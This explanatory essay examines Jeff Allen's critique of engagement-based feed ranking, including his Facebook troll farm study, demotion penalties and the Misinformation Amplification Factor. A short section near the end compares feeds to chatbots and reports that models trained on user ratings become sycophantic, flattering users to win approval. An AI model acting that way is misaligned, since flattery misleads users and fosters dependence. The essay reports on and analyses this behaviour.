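# Jeff Allen on Engagement-Based Ranking and Quality-Based Alternatives

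## Who is Jeff Allen, and what did he find at Facebook?

Jeff Allen is a data scientist who worked at Facebook and Instagram from 2016 to 2019 and in 2021 co-founded the Integrity Institute, a think tank of current and former technology workers. He criticizes engagement-based ranking, which orders the posts in a feed mainly by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them. Engagement means recorded actions such as views, likes, comments and shares. Allen argues that this kind of ranking promotes low-quality, manipulative and harmful posts, and that platforms should instead define quality, measure it and rank by it.

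Allen's best-known evidence is an internal Facebook study he finished in October 2019. It covered thousands of Facebook pages run from Kosovo and Macedonia with a mostly American audience. MIT Technology Review's *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook before 2020 election* (2021) made the study public.

### From search ranking to integrity work

Allen started out as a researcher in New York University's physics department and left academia for data science in 2013. He first worked at About.com, an online publisher, where his job was to reverse-engineer Google's search algorithm to work out what it ranked highly, according to an interview with the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics (IDDP), *Navigating Data Integrity and Digital Policy* (2023). Publishers that depend on search traffic will make more of whatever ranks well. The experience taught him how a platform's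 ranking can set the incentives for a whole industry, an idea behind most of what he has argued since.

Allen joined Facebook in 2016, on the local search team. In Jackson (2025), *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, a podcast conversation, he says he moved into integrity work in late 2017 or early 2018. Integrity teams work inside platform companies to reduce the harm their products do to people and societies. Facebook was then dealing with scandals over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users, and the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Kremlin-backed organisation that had posed as American groups around the 2016 election. Management told every product team to set up its own integrity team, and Allen first joined the one for Pages, the public profiles that businesses, publishers and causes use to gather followers.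 By his account, the IRA had reached more than 100 million Americans through Pages. He remembers the period warmly and says the company took the problem seriously.

He later moved to Instagram's integrity team and left the company at the end of 2019. The former employee who gave the study to MIT Technology Review said Allen left partly out of frustration that leadership had "effectively ignored" his research. Allen declined to comment.

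He still thinks in terms of incentives. He told IDDP that change could come from inside the companies with the right incentive structures, and that transparency was the most important tool for achieving it. He applied the same reasoning to generative AI, arguing that if platforms reward low-effort machine-written material with views and traffic, outlets that do original reporting will struggle and online publishing could enter a "death spiral".

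### How a feed is built

Allen objects to one way of filling in the details of a procedure that all the social platforms share. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking and Design Transparency* (2021), a slide deck with no named author, sets out the procedure's steps.

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers an inventory of posts it could show. Besides posts from accounts the user follows, this can include posts that a friend has reshared or liked and, on a service like YouTube, any public video. For each post, the system then computes features, which are discrete facts about the post, the user, or the two together. Examples include whether the user has liked something from this creator before, whether people with similar tastes like the post, and whether any source elsewhere on the internet vouches for it.

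Each machine-learning model takes in the features and predicts one thing, usually the probability of an action such as a like, a comment or a reshare. A model can also predict a property of the post, such as whether it is harmful or high quality. The system combines the predictions into a single score, applies any business rules the company has added, and sorts the inventory from the highest score to the lowest.

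To illustrate the last steps with invented numbers, suppose the score is a weighted sum in which a like counts 1, a comment 10 and a reshare 20. For a cousin's holiday photo, the models predict a probability of 0.20 for a like, 0.02 for a comment and 0.001 for a reshare, so the photo scores 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.42. For a recycled joke from a page the user has never heard of, they predict 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, so the joke scores 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.80. The joke ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to click "like" on it. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the joke or whether the page copied it.

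The company's targets shape the ranking procedure, even where no model refers to them. Engineers constantly propose changes to the ranking, and the company tests them in experiments and uses its chosen metrics to decide which ones to launch. Suppose a team adds a model for quality, and users then see better sources but comment a little less. If the company judges launches by comments, it will probably reject the change. Over hundreds of such decisions, the feed drifts towards the target, whatever any single engineer intended.

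Engagement-based ranking orders posts mainly by the actions users are predicted to take. It relies heavily on each user's own history and is judged against engagement targets. Quality-based ranking orders posts by estimated quality and relevance, with quality defined in published criteria. It relies more on structural features such as PageRank, Google's measure of how many others link to a source and how well linked those others are.

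Real systems can mix the two, since a feed that ranks posts by predicted likes may also include a model for harm. In practice, the two approaches differ in which predictions count most toward the score and which metric the company uses to decide what to launch.

### The "troll farm" pages

Allen's study was the fourth and last part of 18 months of work on what Facebook staff called troll farms, professional groups that coordinate provocative posts across networks of pages. Sydney Business Insights gives its main title as "How Communities are Exploited on Our Platforms".

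As of October 2019, Allen counted about 15,000 pages with a majority-American audience whose operators were in Kosovo and Macedonia. Together they reached 140 million US users a month and 360 million users worldwide a week. Of the 140 million, 75% had never followed any of the pages. For comparison Allen treated the whole network as if it were one page, and on that footing it was the largest in the United States. Walmart's came second, at 100 million. He then did the same for the pages aimed at particular communities, with the results that MIT Technology Review reported:

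| Audience of the pooled pages | Users reached a month | Had never followed any of the pages | Size against other pages for that audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Americans | 75 million | 95% | Largest, 20 times the next |
| Women | 60 million | 90% | Fifth largest |
| African Americans | 30 million | 85% | Largest, 3 times the next |
| Native Americans | 400,000 | 90% | Second largest |

The comparison makes the troll farms' reach look more impressive than it is, because 15,000 pages together should reach more people than one retailer. But Allen also looked at individual pages, which avoids this problem. Troll farms ran all 15 of the top pages aimed at Christian Americans, 10 of the top 15 aimed at Black Americans and 4 of the top 12 aimed at Native Americans. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) quotes Allen as writing that Facebook had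 given the largest voice in the African American community to people who had "never had an interaction with an African American".

Two later accounts misreport the figures. Sydney Business Insights dates them to the run-up to the 2016 election, which is three years too early. Hao (2021) writes in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, a follow-up investigation for MIT Technology Review, that the farms reached "nearly half a million Americans", but the figure in the original article was nearly half of all Americans.

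### Why Allen blamed the design

Three quarters of the pages' audience had never followed them, so Allen concluded that "it is our platform that is choosing" to give the operators their reach. He rejected the explanation that people like sentimental memes and operators in Kosovo simply supply them.

He traced that reach to three features of the product, each from a different step of the procedure above. First, the inventory was open, so a page's post could appear in the feeds of people who had never followed the page if a friend commented on it or reshared it. Second, the score favoured posts likely to draw the most engagement. Third, Facebook did not penalise pages for posting wholly unoriginal material. A post that has gone viral once will probably do so again, so an operator could copy proven posts from Black Americans' pages, or from Reddit and Twitter, onto one or dozens of their own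 pages. Operators could therefore build a huge following in a community they knew nothing about.

The operators mostly wanted money, so they posted whatever drew engagement. Allen added that the farms moved towards misinformation, clickbait and divisive politics over time because such material tends to draw more engagement. Facebook was also paying some of them through Instant Articles, a programme that showed publishers' articles inside Facebook's app and shared the advertising revenue. According to Hao, Allen found that at one point as many as 60% of the web domains enrolled in it used the spammy writing tactics of clickbait farms.

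The 75% figure is good evidence that most of the audience did not choose the source, but weaker evidence that users' choices played no part, since a friend's reshare is also a choice and reshares carry any popular post to people who do not follow its author. The same percentage for Walmart or a newspaper would help show how unusual the troll farms were. Reach is also a generous measure, because it counts a person who scrolled past one post in a month the same as a person who saw fifty. Nor does it measure how much of the material was false or harmful and how much was recycled jokes. Still, the study establishes that Facebook's feed showed an enormous audience copied posts from people with no tie to the communities they addressed, and that Facebook's own analyst told the company so a year before the 2020 election.

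Allen was especially worried about that election. The farms were reaching the same groups that the IRA had targeted in 2016, and he wrote of "possible ties" between them. The evidence for ties was thin. BuzzFeed News had reported in 2018 that at least one indicted IRA member had visited Macedonia around the time the first troll farms appeared there, but it found no concrete proof of a connection, and Facebook said its own investigations had found none. Allen's other argument did not depend on a connection. He argued that if spammers with no knowledge of American life could reach 30 million people through pages for African Americans, a hostile state could use the same methods, and he thought nobody should be surprised to find the IRA already doing so.

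### The remedy, and Facebook's reply

Allen wrote that in the first half of 2019 Facebook made a major effort to remove clickbait farms from its payment programmes, by checking publishers for originality and cutting off those who mostly copied. But he complained that this left the feed unchanged. "[W]e have not fundamentally changed the way our platform operates," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Salon. An operator who loses one page can start another, and will do so as long as copied posts keep doing well in the feed.

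So Allen proposed a different way to rank content, which Hao describes as using a "graph-based authority measure". This is a score based on a page's position in the network of links and citations, as in PageRank. It would tend to raise news organisations in the ranking and lower clickbait pages. The idea would naturally appeal to someone who used to reverse-engineer Google, because an operator can copy a viral post in seconds but has a much harder time getting reputable sites to link to the page that carries it.

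When the study became public, Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told MIT Technology Review that the company had already been looking into the matter when Allen wrote it, and had since set up teams, written new policies and taken "aggressive enforcement actions" against such groups. The magazine's fact-checkers found five of the pages from the study still active, including the largest one aimed at African Americans. Osborne later told Hao that the new policies included penalties for pages that operated from one country while posing as local to another, and for pages that built an audience on one topic then switched to another. Allen and Victoire Rio, a researcher who tracks platform abuse in Myanmar, both said the fundamental loopholes remained open.

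The other reply came from David Agranovich, Facebook's director of global threat disruption, who tweeted that the pages belonged to "financially motivated spammers, not overt influence ops", and that conflating the two helped nobody. He had a point about the coverage. The computer scientist Filippo Menczer, for example, wrote of "disinformation campaigns based in Eastern Europe" in *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* (2021). But the tweet didn't rebut Allen, who had himself said that the motives were mostly financial. Spammers are arguably a better test case for Allen's purposes than propagandists, who push a message whether or not it is popular. Spammers post what the ranking rewards, so their posts are a fair guide to what that is.

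Hao also doubts the distinction holds in practice. Her clearest case is Twinmark Media, a clickbait company in the Philippines that moved from celebrity news to promoting Rodrigo Duterte during his 2016 presidential campaign. Many people assumed politicians had hired it, but former employees said they had found by experimenting that pro-Duterte posts did well. Neither Osborne's statement nor Agranovich's tweet disputed Allen's reach figures.

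Allen studied the problem again from outside the company when he wrote a clustering algorithm for Hao's investigation. The algorithm used public data to find pages that posted the same material in close coordination and targeted speakers of languages little used in the country where the operators were based. It found more than 2,000 such pages in Cambodia and Vietnam. It also found over 400 foreign-run pages with mainly American audiences, in clusters linked to Facebook's payment programmes. Osborne called the analysis "flawed" and said that many of the pages had never earned money on Facebook. He also confirmed that about half of the Cambodian pages had at some point registered directly for a payment programme, more than the 35% Hao and Allen had found.

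### The Integrity Institute

By then Allen had co-founded the Integrity Institute with Sahar Massachi, who had worked on election integrity at Facebook. In January 2021, Massachi began sending former colleagues a memo on what was wrong with social platforms and how to fix it. In a Protocol report on the launch, excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Integrity Institute*, the journalist Issie Lapowsky writes that Massachi used objections to recruit people, telling anyone who disagreed with a fifth of the memo that they were welcome to come and argue about it in public. Allen had been thinking about an independent integrity body for years. The two launched the Institute in October 2021, while the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures were in the news, with 11 recruits who had worked for nine platforms between them. The Institute later reported more than 80 members in a funding announcement.

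In their founding letter, *A note from our Founders*, Allen and Massachi called the Institute an "open-source integrity team" and compared its members to city planners, who build speed bumps and sewers so that safety does not depend on manual intervention. They also promised to keep their non-disclosure agreements, which is why Allen did not comment on his own study even as it circulated in full. Allen became the Institute's chief research officer. The founders wrote that members disagree on many things, and the Institute's slides on ranking mark where background ends and the members' consensus begins, so Allen's positions and the Institute's are not necessarily the same.

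## Why would ranking by engagement favour harmful posts?

Allen's argument about harmful posts starts from a 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, rather than from the troll farm study. Facebook's researchers had found that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Zuckerberg called this the "natural engagement pattern". It held wherever the company drew the line, and for almost every category of content, including nudity and hate speech.

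Integrity workers call posts that stay just inside the line borderline content. In *Social Media and the Spread of Harmful Content*, a talk to a medical audience, Allen (2022) describes, for example, how sadness shades into self-harm and exaggeration into harmful misinformation. He doesn't find the pattern surprising, since drivers slow down to look at accidents and supermarkets put tabloids by the checkout. He is concerned about what happens when a machine ranks posts by that reaction.

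### Allen's derivation

The fullest written version of the argument is in an appendix to Allen's *Why Is Instagram Search More Harmful Than Google Search?* (2024). It starts with Zuckerberg's chart, which shows engagement rising as posts get closer to the limit of what the rules allow. If the platform's models predict engagement well, predicted engagement also rises as posts near the limit.

Allen then swaps the axes, putting the predicted score along the bottom and nearness to the limit up the side. He expects the curve still to rise, because the two quantities are positively correlated. Nobody can measure "nearness" across billions of posts, so he replaces it with a figure platforms can count, the percentage of posts at each score that break the rules. Posts scoring between 0.9 and 1 should include a larger share of harmful ones than posts scoring between 0 and 0.1. Since a feed shows the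 highest-scoring posts first, harmful posts will tend to "float to the top". Allen told the medical audience that every platform could publish this chart.

The swap is the weak step. A positive correlation does guarantee that a straight line fitted through the points slopes upwards whichever way round the axes go. It doesn't guarantee that the harmful share rises at every score, and a feed mostly shows posts from the very top. Take 1,000 invented posts, 100 of them harmful:

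| Predicted score | Harmless posts | Harmful posts | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The harmful posts average 0.30 and the harmless ones about 0.21, as we would expect from the natural engagement pattern. Yet a feed with room for 100 posts would show no harmful ones.

To see what further condition Allen needs, let π be the share of all posts that are harmful, f_H(s) the proportion of harmful posts that get score s, and f_B(s) the same proportion for harmless posts. The harmful share at score s is then

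π f_H(s) / [π f_H(s) + (1 − π) f_B(s)].

This rises with s exactly when the ratio f_H(s)/f_B(s) does, which statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio property. The condition holds if, for example, both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the harmful curve is centred on a higher score. It fails if harmless posts' scores vary much more than harmful ones', which is quite possible. A wedding announcement or a last-minute goal may draw more engagement than any conspiracy theory, and the share of posts that are harmful would then peak somewhere below the highest scores.

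Another, smaller gap is that Zuckerberg's remark was about permitted posts that come close to breaking the rules, whereas Allen's final chart counts posts that broke them. The pattern probably continues for those posts, but that is an extra assumption.

The derivation gives a good reason to expect the chart to rise, but only data can show whether it rises all the way up. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which Allen co-authored, reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. It cites Allen's 2019 internal analysis at Facebook, which found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality under the company's own scoring system. That is close to the chart he describes, but it covers low quality in general rather than rule-breaking. A 2020 Facebook analysis found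 that, among the top 1 or 2% of posts by reach, users rated more as "bad for the world" than average and fewer as "good for the world", which counts against a dip at the top.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that such figures can mislead. If a feed shows only posts that are very engaging or very good, any mediocre post it shows must be very engaging. Engagement and quality will then look negatively related among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all the posts the feed could have shown. The workshop's participants still thought the negative relationship was real, and many found it stronger for political and health content. Facebook evidently agreed about politics, since in 2021 it stopped ranking political posts higher because of predicted comments and shares.

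Allen thinks personalisation makes matters worse for some people. The models predict from each user's history, so someone who lingers on borderline posts will get more of them. He uses this to reconcile two claims from a 2021 Senate hearing. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said self-harm imagery made up only 0.05% of what users saw, while senators said that test accounts which liked such material were then shown large amounts of it. Allen says both were right. If 1% of users see self-harm imagery in 5% of their posts and everyone else sees none, the average is 0.05%.

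### Does demotion solve the problem?

The remedy that Zuckerberg set out in 2018 was to keep ranking by engagement and add demotion, which lowers a post's score when a classifier predicts that it is harmful or breaks the rules. Allen, who was then an employee, says he argued at the time that this wouldn't work. As a rough guess at the formula behind Instagram's search, he offers

score = P(engagement) − 10 × P(violating).

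Some invented values show how it behaves:

| Post | P(engagement) | P(violating) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Harmful | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Harmful, reworded | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The demotion works until the author rewords the post. The new version is just as harmful and engaging, but it ranks above the helpful post once the classifier's estimate drops below 0.02.

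A heavier penalty can also push down posts it wasn't meant for. With a weight of 50, the reworded post's score goes back to −0.20. But people recovering from eating disorders use the same slang and coded spellings, partly to get past the same classifiers. If a recovery group's post also gets an estimate of 0.01, its score is 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, and it ranks below the reworded post.

Allen expects that rewording a harmful post will get it past a classifier most of the time. A classifier learns about a new harm only after the platform has found it, labelled it and retrained the model, and communities that promote eating disorders keep changing their words and images. The platform also needs a working classifier in every language. When Allen searched Instagram for "bulimia" with the app set to English, 11 of the top 15 results were in Spanish. He suspected that the Spanish classifier was weaker,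 but said there might simply be more Spanish posts on the subject.

Allen's more basic complaint is that demotion doesn't identify good posts. If a clinic's advice and a stranger's crash diet both get a violation estimate of 0, their ranking depends on engagement alone. His co-founder Massachi (2022) makes a related point about incentives in *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose*, comparing a ban on one kind of behaviour to a ten-foot dam across a river. The incentive remains, just as the water still runs downhill, and the more the ban blocks, the greater the reward for finding a way round it.

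Allen's statement that demotion "just doesn't work" is too strong, and the workshop paper he co-wrote contains much of the evidence against it. Facebook switched off some quality measures for a random group of users, mainly the demotion of clickbait and of pages stuffed with adverts. After a month these users were slightly more active than other users, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.

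Those results are about usage. The best evidence on harm comes from 2020, when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the normal feeds used quality measures as well as engagement predictions, so those measures had probably been demoting such posts.

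The language problem also looks easier to solve than Allen suggests. A Facebook model that predicted whether users would call a comment high or low quality reportedly performed well in languages other than English. Language models that read dozens of languages should make it even easier to judge quality across languages, and some of the workshop's participants expected generative AI to make labelling cheaper and more comprehensive.

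Instagram can also go further than demoting a post. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, say the platform bars some sensationalist and misleading content from recommendations, however much engagement it attracts. This amounts to an infinite penalty, which extra engagement from rewording a post can't offset. But a person or an automated system still has to recognise the post as barred content.

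A company can also turn demotion off. In January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta, the parent of Facebook and Instagram, was removing or scaling back automated systems that reduce the spread of false information (Silverman, 2025, *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it's also offering bonuses for viral content*). This seems to me the best practical argument for Allen's position, since posts that had been demoted can rise in the rankings again without any change to the engagement models.

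### Engagement as a proxy

Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the real goal. Comments, for example, are useful to a platform because people often comment on things they value and because a computer can count them. The danger is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

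Selection is part of the problem. People comment on posts that they value and on posts that provoke them. The number of comments may be a fair guide to value across all posts, but a feed picks the handful with the most predicted comments out of thousands, and provocative posts will be overrepresented in that handful. People who post then notice what gets picked and make more posts like it, which further weakens the link between comments and value.

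A company can respond by choosing a better proxy. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos to maximise clicks, but a worthless video can get clicks with a misleading title. YouTube then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention (how many users keep coming back) rose in the long run.

Allen doesn't mention Goodhart in his Instagram article, but an example he used while working at the company makes much the same point. Instagram's mission at the time was to connect people with the people and things they love. Allen says that as a smoker he "loved" nicotine, which would only take his money and years off his life. He also loves mathematics, which got him into a good college and fulfilling jobs. A system that records only how often he returns to each would treat the two alike.

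### What producers learn from the ranking

Allen traces the worry about producers back to Google's founders. In his conversation with Jackson, he recalls that Larry Page and Sergey Brin foresaw in their original PageRank paper that the top search result would be valuable enough for people to manipulate the ranking to get it. The troll farms did this with Facebook's feed, and Meta has since made the reward more direct.

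Silverman reports that in early 2025 Meta was expanding a programme that pays creators bonuses based on views and engagement, just as it prepared to stop working with fact-checkers in the United States. Meta had a rule against paying for posts that its fact-checkers labelled false, but it cannot apply that rule without their labels. One page that spread a false story about cash bounties for reporting undocumented immigrants had received so many penalties that it could not earn money, and its manager called the end of fact-checking "great information".

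Silverman's newsroom, ProPublica, found 95 pages that regularly posted made-up headlines and had a combined total of more than 7.7 million followers. Meta removed 81 after ProPublica asked about them. The company would not say whether any were in the bonus programme, and the operator of one network said its pages weren't, so the case is better evidence of an incentive than of actual payments. Allen asked, "[W]hat is the protection now against viral hoaxes for profit?" He thought crowdsourced notes might eventually work as well as fact-checking, but objected to dropping fact-checking before the notes were ready.

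Generative AI makes it easier to respond to these incentives. The news site 404 Media had already found overseas spammers earning payouts from Meta with AI-generated images, some of emaciated people. Fact-checkers rarely touch such pictures because they contain no checkable claim. In a 2025 Bloomberg article excerpted by the AI Incident Database, Allen says that real events and human jokes are a limited pool of content and "AI enlarges that pool". He compares the result to an algae bloom that suffocates other life. The more posts a ranking system has to choose from, the more extreme its top few will be, even if the average post stays the same. Hindi (2026) reports in *Romero* that by August 2026 platforms were looking for ways to keep mass-produced AI content from overwhelming feeds without rejecting AI altogether.

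### Why platforms keep doing it

*Ranking by Engagement*, an essay by Cunningham, a founding fellow of the Integrity Institute, reports that experiments consistently find substantially higher long-run retention with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones. In the 2020 experiments, users who lost the normal ranking spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Some of the difference may come from the quality measures in the normal feeds, but hardly anyone in the industry doubts that engagement predictions help.

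Cunningham also says that leaders care more about retention than engagement, and would give up a good deal of engagement for a little more retention. This suggests that companies are not simply chasing clicks. But people also keep smoking cigarettes, so high retention doesn't show that a product is good for them.

Harmful posts don't all affect retention in the same way, which complicates Allen's argument. Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as clickbait, scams and misleading headlines, from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan speech. Both draw engagement. Low-quality posts tend to drive users away, so a company that wants retention already has a reason to demote them. Sensitive posts typically keep users coming back, and when platforms asked users about them, the answers were often fairly positive. Those answers are hard to reconcile with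 Zuckerberg's remark that people say they dislike borderline posts.

A company that promotes clickbait is therefore using a poor proxy for its own goal and can profit from a better one. Promoting hate speech, however, may give the company what it wants, along with many of the users who see it. The case against promoting it has to rest on other grounds, such as harm to the people it targets, which retention data and user surveys may not capture.

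### The comparison with chatbots

Chatbots have recently shown a similar problem. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which are a proxy for helpfulness just as "likes" are a proxy for value. People tend to rate agreement and praise highly, and this leads to sycophancy, which Georgetown Law (2025) describes as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both effects.

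A speaker in Issues in Science and Technology's *Making AI Chatbots Safer* compares chatbots to social media, arguing that many chatbots are built to maximise engagement and that telling users what they want to hear is one way to do it. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that the technology doesn't make flattery inevitable. He blames companies' design decisions, much as Allen blames Facebook's. The parallel is limited because a feed can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a flattering answer for each user.

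Allen does not make this comparison in his 2022 talks, his Instagram article or his conversation with Jackson, which are about feeds and search. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Can AI break the engagement trap?* (2025), which presents his reflections on the state of trust and safety, mentions AI in its title, but as a possible way out of the problem. The Integrity Institute has separately compiled a review of research on chatbots and young people's mental health, which is by its staff and members rather than Allen alone.

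## Do measurements show that platforms amplify misinformation?

Several independent measurements show that false and low-quality posts tend to draw more engagement than other posts. It is harder to show that ranking is the cause. Experiments comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones mostly find that ranking favours angry or partisan posts, but their results conflict on whether it favours misinformation.

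Some of the confusion comes from the word "amplify", which can mean either that a false post gets more attention than its author's other posts, or that an algorithm shows people more false posts than they would otherwise see. Allen measured the extra attention that false posts get. Testing the algorithm's effect requires comparing feeds.

### The Misinformation Amplification Factor

Shortly before the November 2022 US midterm elections, Allen began tracking how misinformation performed on five platforms. His *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard* defines the Misinformation Amplification Factor (MAF) as engagement on a misinformation post divided by the same creator's usual engagement. A MAF of 10 means that the false post got ten times the engagement that creator's posts usually get.

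The Institute took its posts from articles by members of the International Fact-Checking Network. For each post that the fact-checkers had found false, it averaged the engagement on the creator's posts from the previous two weeks, or on the creator's previous 15 posts if there were few in that time. It excluded creators with fewer than 15 earlier posts. MediaPost's *TikTok And Twitter Amplify Most Misinformation, Report Finds* reports a sample of almost 600 fact-checked posts in September 2022.

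To get one figure for each platform, Allen averaged the logarithms of the ratios and converted the result back to a ratio. He did this because engagement roughly follows a log-normal distribution, in which most posts get little and a few get an enormous amount. For example, three posts with ratios of 1, 4 and 16 have base-4 logarithms of 0, 1 and 2. These average 1, which converts back to a ratio of 4, while the ordinary average of the ratios is 7. The difference is larger when there are extreme values, and some Facebook posts in his data had ratios as high as 35,000. If 99 posts had a ratio of 1 and one had a ratio of 35,000, the ordinary average would be about 351, but the logarithmic average would be about 1.1.

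These were the results in autumn 2022:

| Platform | MAF | 90% interval | Engagement counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 35 | 25–51 | Favourites, replies, retweets |
| TikTok | 29 | 9.5–91 | Views |
| YouTube | 6.1 | 3.3–12 | Views |
| Facebook | 4.2 | 3.5–5.0 | Reactions, comments, shares |
| Instagram | 2.9 | 2.4–3.5 | Likes, comments |

Every interval lies above 1. The gap between Twitter and Facebook is far too large to be sampling noise, but TikTok's interval is so wide that TikTok could rank above or below Twitter.

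Allen attributed the differences between platforms to their design. Retweeting took a tap and a confirmation, while Facebook users had to choose how to share a post and were prompted to add a comment. TikTok recommended public videos to anyone, whether or not they followed the creator. Instagram then had few ways for a post to travel beyond its author's followers. Facebook video had a MAF of 14, well above the platform's overall 4.2, and the Facebook posts with the highest ratios were all Reels, short videos that Facebook distributes mainly through recommendations. Allen expected Facebook's overall MAF to rise as the platform showed people more Reels.

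Allen's *Misinformation Amplification Analysis in the US Midterm Elections* applied the ratio to false claims about voting and the integrity of elections. Facebook's figure was 3.0 (1.6–5.6) and Instagram's was 2.0 (1.3–3.0), neither significantly different from the platform's overall MAF. Twitter's was 6.6 (3.0–14), compared with 32 for misinformation of all kinds. Allen suggested that Twitter might have had special safeguards for elections, or that the false claims then circulating were too vague to go viral. He also noted that Twitter had deleted some of the accounts behind the most popular false claims, so he had no baseline for those accounts and the figure was probably too low. The weekly figures hadn't changed significantly on any platform in two months.

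These figures are now historical, since Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and later renamed it X, and the other platforms have changed too. The Integrity Institute's *Misinformation Amplification Analyses* lists one repeat, for Nigeria's 2023 election, in which Twitter's figure was again well above Facebook's. No outside group appears to have repeated the measurement with Allen's method.

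### What could produce a high ratio?

Fact-checkers are more likely to notice a post that has already spread, which could produce a high MAF even if falsehood had no effect on engagement. Suppose the engagement on a creator's posts is log-normal with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms, so that about two-thirds of posts get between 0.4 and 2.7 times the typical number of likes. If fact-checkers picked only the best-performing of every 15 posts, the MAF would be about 3.5, even if every post were true. Selection that strong could account for most of Facebook's figure and all of Instagram's, but it would leave much of Twitter's unexplained.

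Allen acknowledged the problem. He replied that fact-checkers also investigate many posts with very little engagement, and that they sometimes search for as many copies of a false claim as they can find. When they do, they may name the "primary" post that first caught their attention, and Allen checked that his findings were consistent when he excluded those posts. This is a good answer, though a fact-checker's search may still turn up the more popular copies first. Allen also interprets the MAF suitably narrowly, as a measure of the extra distribution to expect from "a well crafted lie" rather than from every false post.

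Two other biases make the MAF too low. If a creator often posts misinformation, their baseline already includes some of it. The baseline also seems to be an ordinary average, which a few very popular posts can raise. If someone's posts get 10, 10 and 100 likes, the average is 40 and the three ratios are 0.25, 0.25 and 2.5. The geometric mean of those ratios is about 0.54, so even a typical set of posts scores below 1.

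Facebook's fact-checking programme could have distorted the comparison between platforms, since it directs its partners towards some claims and away from others. To test this, Allen restricted the data to claims for which a fact-checker had listed both a Facebook post and a Twitter post, and found almost the same gap. Fact-checkers who reviewed more Facebook posts, and so presumably reached less popular ones, got slightly lower ratios, but the Facebook ratios for individual fact-checkers ranged only from 2.3 to 6.3. Allen could not rule out that Facebook's tools hid the most viral posts from its partners.

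The different definitions of engagement are a more serious obstacle to comparing platforms. Suppose an account's posts normally reach 1,000 people and get 20 likes. If a false post reaches the same 1,000 people and gets 60 likes, its MAF is 3, even though the platform didn't show it to any more people. On TikTok and YouTube, where Allen counted views, the same post would score 1. Twitter's 35 and TikTok's 29 therefore measure different things.

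The example also shows why the MAF can't separate the effects of ranking, users' taste and resharing. Allen set out to measure amplification through "either their algorithms or platform design", so he can fairly count easy retweeting as amplification. But if retweets caused most of Twitter's MAF of 35, a better ranking formula might reduce it only a little. The comparison of identical claims is some evidence that design matters, because the claims were equally false on both platforms. However, the audiences and the accounts that posted the claims were different, and Allen thought that Twitter's culture of retweeting played a part.

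Some of the MAF may come from the extra engagement that surprising posts get, whether true or false. A useful control would be the same ratio for posts that fact-checkers had investigated and found accurate. The Institute labelled such posts, but Allen published results only for the false ones.

### Do bad sources do better even without an algorithm?

A much larger study, *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025), avoids the selection problem by starting from every link to a news site. (The Allen here is Jennifer Allen, a misinformation researcher.) The researchers collected more than 10 million posts, most of them from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They scored each post by the quality of the site it linked to, using combined expert ratings of 11,520 domains, and compared posts by the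 same user. This controls for follower count and anything else that stays constant about a person.

On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares than the same user's links to better ones. The difference was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. This is good evidence for Allen's premise that people engage more with worse material, and it weakens any claim that algorithms create the pattern. Algorithms could still do harm, because a system that ranks by predicted engagement would learn this preference and promote lower-quality links.

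But the effect was small. Links to the worst sites got about 7% more engagement than links to the best, whereas Allen's lowest overall MAF for any platform was 2.9. The studies measured different things. Many articles on a poor site are true or dull, while the posts Allen studied contained specific falsehoods that fact-checkers thought worth checking. The 7% is probably a better estimate of what someone gains by habitually linking to bad sources, and the MAF is probably a better estimate of what they gain from a successful hoax.

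Mosleh and colleagues also had view counts for X, where low quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement. X may have been limiting the spread of low-quality links, or the people who reshared them may have had few followers. Either way, counting likes and reshares can greatly overstate how many extra people see a post, which is a reason for caution about Twitter's MAF of 35.

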